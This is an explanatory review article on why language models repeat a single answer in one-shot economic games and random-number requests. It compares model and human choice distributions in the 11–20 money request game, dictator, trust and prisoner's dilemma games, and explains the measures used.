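# Why Language Models Concentrate on One Answer in One-Shot Games

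## One-shot games and how a model's answers are measured

A language model is a program that generates text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Economists and computer scientists give these models the same short games they have long given people in laboratories. Each game has two or more players, a few possible actions and a payoff for every combination of actions. The researchers ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. The share of each answer is the model's response distribution. Different people playing such a game usually choose a range of actions, while a model often repeats a single one.

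### The games

In a one-shot game, the players meet only once, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) presents such a game to a model as a short prompt. Foster tells the model that another participant with the same information will choose at the same time and that the two will not interact again, then lists what both players earn in each of the four outcomes. Foster labels the actions with neutral letters such as J and F, and does not ask the model to randomize or even to earn as much as it can.

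The stag hunt, the opening example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, illustrates the basic terms. Two hunters each choose between hunting deer, which takes two people, and hunting hare, which one person can do alone. If both hunt deer, they get 2 each. A hare is worth 1 whatever the other hunter does, and a lone deer hunter gets 0. "Hunt deer" is a pure strategy because it always means the same action. "Toss a coin and hunt deer on heads" is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both hunting deer is an equilibrium because a hunter who switched to hare would drop from 2 to 1. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to deer would get 0.

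Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side. Suppose the other player shows heads with probability q. The matcher then earns 2q − 1 points on average from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so the matcher is willing to randomize only if q = ½. The same reasoning applies to the other player, so in equilibrium both show heads half the time. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to actions.

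A mixed strategy describes how one player randomizes, so a spread of choices across many people does not prove that any of them randomizes. If fifty people would always show heads and fifty others would always show tails, a count of one choice from each would look much like the result of a hundred coin tosses.

When a game has several equilibria, as the stag hunt does, the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one players will choose. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that players can still coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff, so each can expect the other to choose it. Schelling asked students how they would meet a stranger in New York without talking beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many picked the clock at Grand Central Station at noon, though any other place would have worked if both had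 gone there. In *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) give a smaller example in which two players who need to match may both choose Heads over Tails because people say "heads and tails" more often than the reverse. They distinguish such labels from cues in the payoffs, such as an equal split of money. Labels are a cleaner test of focal points because a player may choose an equal split out of a preference for fairness, while hardly anyone has a preference for the word "heads".

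Level-k reasoning is a model in which people think about each other's choices for only a few steps. Suppose everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players guess at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two-thirds of it, about 33. A level-2 player expects 33 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. The guesses reach the equilibrium, 0, only if the reasoning continues forever. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, report that human guesses cluster near these values. They add that few if any real players are at level 0, which mostly describes what level-1 players assume about everyone else.

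### From a prompt to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula assumes temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Other temperatures sharpen or flatten them before a token is drawn.

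Suppose a game has three actions, A, B and C, with logits 3.0, 1.3 and 0.2, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The exponentials are about 20.1, 3.7 and 1.2, which add up to 25.0, so the probabilities are about 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Each extra unit of gap between two actions multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a gap of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, and a gap of 10 means about 22,000 to 1.

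The model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function, which takes a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. In the example, a number below 0.80 could give A, a number from 0.80 to 0.95 could give B, and a higher number could give C. The model adds the new token to the text and repeats the process until it produces an end marker. A second call with the same prompt starts from the same probabilities, apart from small differences in computer arithmetic, but uses new random numbers.

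A model's logits depend on its training. Developers first produce a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, they use example answers, comparisons between answers, or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant, or instruction-tuned model. The two kinds need different prompts. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked both for random integers. Ansari gave the base models a text to continue, with two requests and their answers followed by a third request without one. For the instruction-tuned models, Ansari used the chat format and began the reply with "Answer: ", so that a number came next in both cases. Otherwise, a difference between the models could have come from the position of the answer rather than from the training.

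A reply can also be long or short. An immediate answer consists of the chosen action and nothing else. If that action is a single token, such as J, the response distribution is the softmax at one position. In another of Foster's conditions the model first reasons in writing and closes with "Therefore, I choose X." Every token of the reasoning is a random draw too, so two calls can reach the last word by different routes. The probability of J is then an average over all the texts r that might come before it:

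P(J) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(J | r)

### What makes a distribution a baseline

The baseline is the distribution of a model's answers when the prompt contains no persona, examples or advice on how to play. Ansari's two solved requests are a partial exception, included for models that only continue text. Each call starts a new conversation because earlier answers would otherwise become part of the prompt, which would then change from one call to the next.

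The wording has to stay identical as well, including the letters and the order of the actions. Foster used 12 versions of each decision, with different letters and both listing orders, and sampled each version separately. If a researcher pools both orders, a model that always picks the first action listed will show a 50:50 split, even though it gives the same answer every time it sees the same prompt.

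In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) gave the models no personas. They told each model only that it was a participant in a behavioural experiment and should return its choice without explanation. Another neutral prompt might give a somewhat different baseline.

A researcher also needs to state the model version, the temperature, whether reasoning was on, and any truncation (a rule that discards unlikely tokens before the draw). Foster could control all of these with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Commercial providers do not disclose every sampler setting, so a baseline for their models describes the service as they deliver it.

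### Counting answers

The most direct way to get the distribution is to call the model n times and count. If an action has true probability p, the usual 95 percent margin of error on its share is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5, the margin is 9.8 percentage points with 100 calls and 3.1 with 1,000, so making ten times as many calls cuts the margin to about a third. For p = 0.9, the margins are 5.9 and 1.9 points. Foster collected 120 replies per decision problem from commercial models and 480 from open-weight models, which give margins of about 9 and 4.5 points at an even split.

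The formula fails when all the replies agree, which is the case that matters most here. After 100 identical replies, it gives a margin of zero, yet the other actions could still have a combined probability of up to about 3 percent. A model that chose its favourite answer 97 percent of the time would still give 100 identical replies in about 5 percent of such samples. After 1,000 identical replies, the limit is about 0.3 percent. Sampling therefore finds a model's favourite answer easily but reveals little about its rare ones. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that thousands of calls are needed for a choice among some 300 airports.

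### Reading the probabilities

A researcher who can see the token probabilities may not need to count sampled answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) read the logits of open-weight models in a forced choice between labelled options. For closed models, they used repeated sampling, as they would with human subjects.

Some answers are longer than one token, so the probability that a model writes "1" includes cases in which it goes on to write "17". Ansari therefore multiplies together the probabilities of a number's tokens and the probability that the model stops after them. Many vocabularies also have separate tokens for a number with and without a leading space, and Ansari adds the probabilities of the two versions. The total over all permitted numbers, called the valid mass, is the probability that the model gives a permitted answer. Dividing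 each number's probability by the valid mass gives its share among permitted answers.

Ansari checked the method against 5,000 sampled replies from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model's most common number had a share of 0.579 by calculation and 0.587 by counting the replies. But the valid mass in that test was only 0.15, so those shares described a small minority of what the model would write.

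Commercial interfaces also limit measurement because they usually return probabilities for only a few top tokens. Montero-Porras and colleagues had the top five at each position and rebuilt two-digit answers from the digits. For analyses that need the full distribution, they excluded any case in which the visible valid answers had a total probability below 0.90. The rule is sensible, but it biases the remaining sample toward concentrated distributions. A model that spreads its probability over 31 numbers may fall below the threshold, while one that puts it all on a single number easily meets it.

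When a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities at the first token don't show which answer it will choose. With its default template, Qwen3-0.6B starts its reply with a start-of-reasoning marker with probability 0.99965, so there is almost no chance of a digit there. Ansari switched reasoning off. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, instead let the model write and read the probabilities at the first token that settles the choice, wherever it falls. They proved that, at temperature 1 and without truncation, the average of these probabilities converges to the same shares as counting the answers, and its variance is never larger. In their test, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, chose between diaper brands at 16 prices, and their method reached adequate accuracy with about a twentieth of the computation that counting needed.

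That saving is possible only when more than one answer is still plausible at the deciding token. If the preceding text has already determined the answer, the probability there is close to 0 or 1 on every run, and reading it gives no more information than counting the answers. A page of reasoning that ends in "Therefore, I choose" has probably already determined the answer, so researchers mostly have to sample answers from models that reason.

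### Four numbers for a distribution

In the three-action example, the model's shares are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose a crowd of people chooses the same actions with shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

| Measure | Calculation | Model | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | largest share | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| Effective number of answers | exp(entropy) | 1.85 | 2.95 |
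| Total variation distance | ½ Σ \|model share − crowd share\| | 0.40 between the two | |

The modal share is the fraction of answers that fall on the most common one. Entropy also reflects how the other answers are distributed. It is 0 when all answers are the same and ln 3, about 1.10 nats, when three answers are equally common. For the model it is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.15 × 1.897 + 0.05 × 2.996, or 0.61 nats. The effective number of answers is easier to picture. It is the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy, which is 1.85 for the model and nearly three for the crowd.

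None of these three measures shows which action is chosen most often. A crowd with shares of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 would match the model on all of them while mostly choosing C. Total variation distance detects the difference. Between the model and the crowd in the table, it is half the sum of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20, or 0.40, so 40 percent of the model's answers would have to change to reproduce the crowd's shares. Between the model and the crowd that prefers C, it is 0.75.

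Small samples inflate this distance. If a uniform source over 30 numbers is sampled 100 times, the counts come out uneven, and their distance from uniform averages about 0.22. In Ansari's check on Qwen3-0.6B, even 5,000 sampled replies gave a distance of 0.728, whereas the calculated distance was 0.708. The greatest possible distance from a uniform distribution over N options is 1 − 1/N, so Ansari divides by that figure when comparing ranges of different sizes.

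### Random draws, repeated answers

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times at temperature 1 for a uniform random integer between 1 and 100. The model returned 42 in 78 percent of the calls.

Each of those calls drew its answer at random, but when one answer has a probability of 0.97, ten separate calls will all give that answer about 74 percent of the time. This explains the repetition but not why the probability is so concentrated. Base models learn from text by many people, who would not all have said 42, and in a game like matching pennies, a player who favours one option loses to anyone who notices. Yet somewhere between the training text and the final softmax, most of the probability ends up on one answer.

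## What models choose in standard games, compared with people

Models also give the same answer repeatedly to questions of taste and morality. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave 14 psychology studies to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, about 1,000 times each at temperature 1. They planned to compare the results with Many Labs 2, which had run the same studies with thousands of people. They could not do the planned analysis for six of the studies because nearly every run gave the same answer to a central question. They called this the "correct answer" effect because the model replied as if such questions had a right answer, and applied the term when at least 99 percent of runs agreed.

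A model's answers can differ from a crowd's in three ways, and this study has an example of each.

- **The most common answer is wrong.** Park and colleagues asked whether the respondent would travel to a distant shop for a discount on an expensive item. The model said yes in every run, but only 32 percent of people did.
- **There is too little spread.** Most people, 83 percent, said it was wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. The model agreed with the majority, but in 100 percent of runs.
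- **The answers respond wrongly to a change in the question.** When the same saving applied to a cheap item, 49 percent of people were willing to travel. The model's answer was still yes in every run.

Surveys like these have no payoffs, so it is hard to say what a good answer would be. Good answers are easier to identify in games, and in one game we can also tell how many steps of reasoning an answer implies.

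### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game for studying level-k reasoning. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more.

Arad and Rubinstein treat a request of 20 as level 0 because it is the obvious choice, the largest sum a player can get for certain. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so a request of 20 − k corresponds to k steps of reasoning. Players have little reason to hold back out of fairness, because the bonus does not come out of the other player's money.

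The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The best reply to any request above 11 is one shekel less, and the best reply to 11 is 20. To find the mixed equilibrium, note that a request of 20 always earns exactly 20, because nobody can ask for 21. Any other request x earns, on average,

x + 20 × P(x + 1)

where P(x + 1) is the probability that the other player asks for x + 1. Players will mix only among requests that earn the same, so this must equal 20, which gives P(x + 1) = (20 − x)/20. The probability of 20 is therefore 5 percent, that of 19 is 10 percent, and so on up to 25 percent for 16. The remaining 25 percent falls on 15. A request of 14 would earn only 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19, so nobody makes it.

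Arad and Rubinstein ran the game with economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. Each student played once, on paper and for real money. 108 students played the basic version, and others played one of two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive. In the costless version, every number below 20 pays 17 shekels plus any bonus, so choosing a lower number in that range costs nothing.

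| Request | Level | Equilibrium, basic and cycle (%) | People, basic (%) | People, cycle (%) | People, costless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 47 | 40 |
| 18 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| 17 | 3 | 20 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| 16 | 4 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
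| 11 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the basic game, 74 percent of the students chose 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45 percent in equilibrium. Only 32 percent chose the most common number, and the effective number of answers was 5.9 out of a possible 10. Most students who chose 17 to 19 explained their request as a chain of steps like the one above. Those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed, and only one student said they reached 16 by a fourth step. The best-fitting statistical model was a mixture of players at levels 0 to 3, mostly 2 and 3, plus some random choice.

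### What the models request

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on the basic game, running 1,000 separate sessions for each between February and April 2024. The prompt contained only the rules and a request for a number and a reason. They used a temperature of 0.5 and got about the same results at 1.

All the models except GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 19 or 20, numbers that only 18 percent of the students chose. Some models gave a single number in over 98 percent of sessions. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time, Claude 3 Opus almost always chose 19, and Claude 3 Sonnet almost always chose 20. In the level-k reading, a player who chooses 20 takes no steps of reasoning, and one who chooses 19 takes one step.

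GPT-3.5's answers covered the whole range, with an average of 15.5, and varied more than the students'. But its stated reasons suggest that part of this variety came from misreading the rules. It defended requests of 12, 15 and 16 by saying each led to the largest possible payment. The two Claude models sometimes wrote that asking for one shekel more than the other player would win the bonus. These are clear errors about a game with three rules, though a model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at its answer.

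Requesting 19 was also not especially profitable. Against the 108 students, it would have earned an average of 19 + 20 × 0.06 = 20.2 shekels, barely more than the 20 guaranteed by requesting 20. Requesting 17 would have earned an average of 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels. Anyone who knew that GPT-4 always asks for 19 could ask for 18 and collect 38.

Gao and colleagues chose this game partly because models were unlikely to have memorized it. When they asked each model for the instructions 100 times, the models almost never produced them. For the better-known game of guessing two-thirds of the average, the models gave the instructions correctly 75 to 100 percent of the time. The models are therefore unlikely to have answered 19 by recalling the published experiment, in which 19 was not the most common answer anyway.

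When Gao and colleagues repeated the test in October 2024, GPT-4 still chose 19 every time. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were as concentrated as before, but their average had fallen from 19.99 to 19.03, which means its usual answer had changed from 20 to 19.

GPT-4o shows the same pattern at temperature 1. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) had it play the basic game 1,000 times without further instructions, and it chose 19 in 87 percent of the games.

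These baselines all come from models released by 2024. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on games of the 11–20 type. However, its prompts state how deeply the other players reason, so it tests whether a model can find the best reply to a known opponent and doesn't measure what the model chooses without that information.

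### How far from human is a constant answer?

Suppose a model always gives the same answer, and a share h of people give that answer too. The model's share is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. The two distributions differ by 1 − h on the chosen answer, and the human shares of the remaining answers also add up to 1 − h. This gives a total variation distance of

½ × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)] = 1 − h

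A model that always asks for 19 is therefore 0.88 away from the students' distribution of answers. Because the students chose different numbers, even the best constant answer, which is their most common choice of 17, is 0.68 away.

The formula also gives a minimum distance for models that nearly always give the same answer. If a model gives some answer with probability m, the distance is at least m − h, regardless of how its other answers are distributed. For GPT-4o in Manning and Horton's test, this minimum is 0.87 − 0.12 = 0.75.

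Gao and colleagues used a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares both distributions, P and Q, with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.693, for distributions with no overlap. Manning and Horton instead report the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), where P is the distribution of people's answers and Q is the model's. This becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people give. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, which is above zero wherever either distribution is.

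If a model always answers 19, M is (1 + 0.12)/2 = 0.56 at 19 and half the human share at every other number. The human sum is 0.88 × ln 2 + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.56), or 0.425. The model's sum is ln(1/0.56), or 0.580. Their average is 0.5025, exactly what Gao and colleagues report for GPT-4. They report the same figure for Llama 2 13B and, in a later test, for GPT-4o at temperature 0.5, so those models must also have answered 19 almost every time.

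Neither measure accounts for how far apart two numbers are. If people choose 17, answers of 18 and 11 count as equally wrong. The Wasserstein distance does account for this, because it is the average distance, here in shekels, that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table shows all three measures for the students' choices in the basic game.

| Compared with the students | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein (shekels) |
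|---|---|---|---|
| Always 17 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Always 19 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Always 20 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.9 |

The Jensen-Shannon values for the eight models ranged from 0.39 for Llama 3 8B to 0.56 for Claude 3 Sonnet, so all eight were further from the students than a program that always answers 17. GPT-3.5 had a value of 0.42 despite its wide spread, since spreading answers over numbers that people seldom choose does little to reduce the distance. The equilibrium mixture is also closer to the students than any of the models, although Arad and Rubinstein's data clearly reject it as a description of the students' choices.

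Random samples always differ a little, so Gao and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the distances. The test pools the human and model answers, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the groups. They repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of these splits in which the divergence was at least as large as the one between the actual human and model answers. It was below 0.0001 for all eight models.

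A small p-value rules out a single shared distribution, but comparing two groups of people might also produce one. Gao and colleagues recruited another 143 people in the United States, whose requests varied about as much as the students' but implied fewer steps of reasoning. Manning and Horton had 955 people play similar games with numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7. In the version closest to the basic game, the most common choice was 8, equivalent to 18 in the original, and choices were spread more evenly than the students'. The most common human answer therefore depends on whom researchers ask and how they present the game. But each group's choices were spread over several answers, so the models' lack of spread is a more reliable difference from people than their preference for 19 over 17.

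*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that a model can match the human distribution only by reproducing a mixture of player types who reason to different depths. Random errors around a single type would not produce the same spread. A level-1 player who sometimes makes random errors would still mostly ask for 19, whereas 62 percent of the students asked for 17 or 18.

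### Sharing, trust and cooperation

The 11–20 game is unusual in having no fair or generous answer. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models also concentrate when money passes between players. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, they ran six well-known games on the leading models of five companies in mid-2024. They collected 50 valid answers from each model for each role and compared them with existing human data. The models' choices were generally much more concentrated than people's and usually matched only some of the peaks in the human distribution.

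In the dictator game, one player divides $100 and the other must accept the split. Most models gave away $50. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case both get nothing. Most models again offered $50, but Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered $90 to $99. As the second player, Llama 3.1 405B demanded at least $50.

In the trust game, an investor sends money to a banker, the amount triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to return. Most models invested about $50, while many people invested everything they had. As bankers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return $100, the $50 investment plus half the profit. In the public goods game, where players contribute to a shared pot, most models put in half their $20.

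The bomb risk game measures attitudes to risk. A player decides how many of 100 boxes to open, earns money for each, and loses it all if one of them contains the bomb. Opening n boxes earns n × (1 − n/100) on average, which is highest at n = 50. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 opened 50 most of the time, while GPT-4o opened 14 on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers varied more, with 44 percent below 50 and 46 percent above.

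In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| Player | Cooperated (%) | Total variation distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0.55 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 100 | 0.55 |

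Here the models' choices varied less than people's, and their most common choice was also different, since a small majority of people defected. The samples are small, so Gemini's 60 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points, and a model that gave the same reply 50 times could still have a defection rate of up to about 6 percent.

Measured by Wasserstein distance across these games, the models were all between 20 and 24 from the human data, while Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 were only 4.5 from each other. Of all the versions tested, an older one, GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, was closest to people, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its relatively diverse choices. They also found more variety in the smaller Llama 3 and Claude 3 models than in the larger ones. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that Llama and Qwen models with fewer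 parameters made more dispersed decisions than GPT and DeepSeek. So in these games the smaller or older models have more human-like variety, although GPT-3.5's poor result in the 11–20 game suggests that more variety does not always mean more accuracy.

Xie and colleagues also ran a behavioural Turing test, with results more favourable to the models. Each round compares one human choice and one model choice, both drawn at random, and the choice more common among people wins as the more likely to be human. Llama 3.1 405B won 46.4 percent of rounds on average. When both choices came from people, each side won only 39.5 percent, with the rest tied. The model scored higher than people did because the test favours typical answers. A model that always gave the most common human choice would never lose a round, even though its answers would not vary at all.

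### Right effects, missing spread

Many experiments test whether a change in conditions raises or lowers the average choice. A model can predict the direction of that change correctly without matching the distribution of people's choices. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested 11 models on nine experiments from operations management, the study of decisions about stock, supply, queues and similar matters. Many of these experiments have several rounds, so the results are not one-shot baselines, but the paper compares averages and distributions in detail.

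The models often reproduced the effects. Qwen 2.5 72B reproduced them in seven of the nine experiments, under a stricter significance threshold than the human replication project used. The smallest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, reproduced them in three. The models most often failed to reproduce the effects in experiments where four players have to interpret each other's actions.

In one of the easier experiments, a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. Compared with the most profitable quantity, people tend to order too little of high-margin products and too much of low-margin ones, and nine of the 11 models showed both biases. But people's orders for the high-margin product varied widely, while even the strongest models put most of theirs on a few values. For Llama 3.3 70B, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and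 people's came from errors in the average and how much from errors in the standard deviation. The standard deviation accounted for more than 70 percent of the distance in four experiments, and the average contributed more in two others.

Low spread can make an effect easier to detect. Suppose two groups of 100 choose numbers whose averages differ by 1. If the standard deviation in each group is 4, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/100), or 0.57. The difference is then 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same difference is 14 standard errors. Park and colleagues found an extreme case with text-davinci-003. People judge an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even if the coat costs more. The gap was 0.78 standard deviations for people in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 for the model, whose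 answers were far more uniform. A researcher who checked only for significance would count this as a successful replication.

### When the rules change

A model that always gives the same answer can also move closer to or further from people's choices because people change theirs. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 asked for 19 in all three versions of the 11–20 game. The share of people asking for 19 was 12 percent in the basic version, 47 percent in the cycle version and 40 percent in the costless version. GPT-4's total variation distance from people was therefore 0.88, 0.53 and 0.60, respectively.

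Manning and Horton's results for GPT-4o show the same pattern. The model mostly asked for 19 in both variants, and its Kullback-Leibler divergence from people's choices was 2.7 in the basic game but only 0.95 in the cycle version and 0.93 in the costless one. Testing only the variants would have made GPT-4o seem much better at imitating people.

Other models did change their answers, but not as people did. In the cycle version, GPT-3.5 moved towards 12, which only 1 percent of people chose. In the costless version, it stopped varying its answers and always asked for 19. Arad and Rubinstein found that the split among 17, 18 and 19 changed significantly among people in the costless version, so a model that imitated people would have had to change too. Gao and colleagues say that people's choices did not change significantly in that version, but this is true only of the combined share of 17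 to 20.

The dictator and ultimatum games differ mainly in whether the recipient can reject the offer. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), people typically give 20 to 30 percent in the dictator game and offer 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game. The models in Xie and colleagues' study that gave half in both games were therefore close to typical human offers in the ultimatum game but gave more than people typically do in the dictator game.

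Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models in both games with different amounts of money. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer, than in the dictator game. Four were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four were one or the other depending on the stakes. Most also lowered their ultimatum offers when the proposer started with some wealth, which people did not do. In research described by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, models kept a larger share of $10,000 than of $10 and usually offered more to humans than to other models. Some gave away well over half. These models changed their offers with the conditions of the game, so a habit of repeating one number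 does not fully explain why they differ from people.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a model can respond as people do. The study used 121 two-player games that more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival played in 2014. Both players earn 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets S and the defector gets T. S ranges from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, so the set includes stag hunts, prisoner's dilemmas and games in which cooperation is always the better choice.

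Three small open-weight models played each game 20 times, without personas. The table compares their cooperation rates with people's and with the equilibrium predictions across all the games.

| Model | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

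People cooperated 48 percent of the time. Llama predicted human behaviour better than the equilibrium predictions of standard theory, which had a correlation of 0.78 with people's behaviour.

With only two actions, the cooperation rate describes the entire distribution, and the total variation distance is the difference between two cooperation rates. Llama did well at matching the distribution of people's choices. Its mean squared difference from people was 0.031, whose square root is about 18 percentage points, while a model that always cooperated would have been wrong by 52 points on average.

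When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for an immediate answer, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after they asked for long answers with guided reasoning steps and used a second model to discard replies with logical errors. They had also repeatedly revised the prompt to remove misunderstandings of the game. The result is therefore evidence of what a model can do with a carefully developed procedure and does not contradict the concentrated baselines.

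A model's choices could correlate highly with people's across games even if they varied little within each game. For example, the model could always cooperate in games where most people do and always defect in the rest. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe Llama's choices as more "binary-like" than the smooth changes predicted by mixed equilibria. Llama may resemble people largely because it switches answers at about the right payoffs, and its answers within a single game may vary less than a human crowd's.

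## Why some answers stand out to a model

A model's training text makes some options more probable than others, even before the model considers what another player might do. The simplest examples are requests for a random choice, which involve no payoffs and no other player.

### Favourite numbers

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. It also gave 7 in 97 percent of calls for a number from 1 to 10, heads in 85 percent of coin tosses, and G in 47 percent of requests for a random letter. When they ruled out its most common number, its answers concentrated on another. Told not to pick 42, it never did, but it gave 37 in 52 percent of calls. With 7 ruled out, it gave 3 in 71 percent.

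They also asked five other models for a number from 1 to 100, again 200 times each.

| Model | Favourite | Share of calls (%) | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11 | 59 |

In 200 random draws, about 87 of the 100 numbers would come up at least once. GPT-5.4 comes much closer to this than the other models, so a strong favourite is common but not inevitable.

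People also have favourites, though weaker ones. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Ansari reports that 28 percent of the 1,770 people in this and three earlier studies said 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people want their answer to look spontaneous. The endpoints and the midpoint seem too obvious, and the even numbers and the multiples of 3 form familiar groups, which leaves 7. For 1 to 100, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) cites a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people, who tended to choose 7, 37, 73 and 77 and to avoid multiples of 10. When asked which number people would choose least, they named 73 and 37.

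A model could learn these habits from what people write. In 28 of Ansari's 33 tests of instruction-tuned models, the favourite number from 1 to 10 was 7. From 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42, which is not one of the survey's popular numbers. Its fame as the answer to everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* may have made it more common in text than among the numbers people pick.

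The base models Ansari tested, which have learned only from text, gave the lowest or highest number only 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as an average number in between. The tendency to avoid endpoints therefore probably comes from text. But the base models gave multiples of 10 about as often as other numbers, and only the instruction-tuned models avoided them. Several base models also spread their answers almost evenly over 1 to 30. In these tests, training on text alone produced only mild preferences, nowhere near a share of 97 percent.

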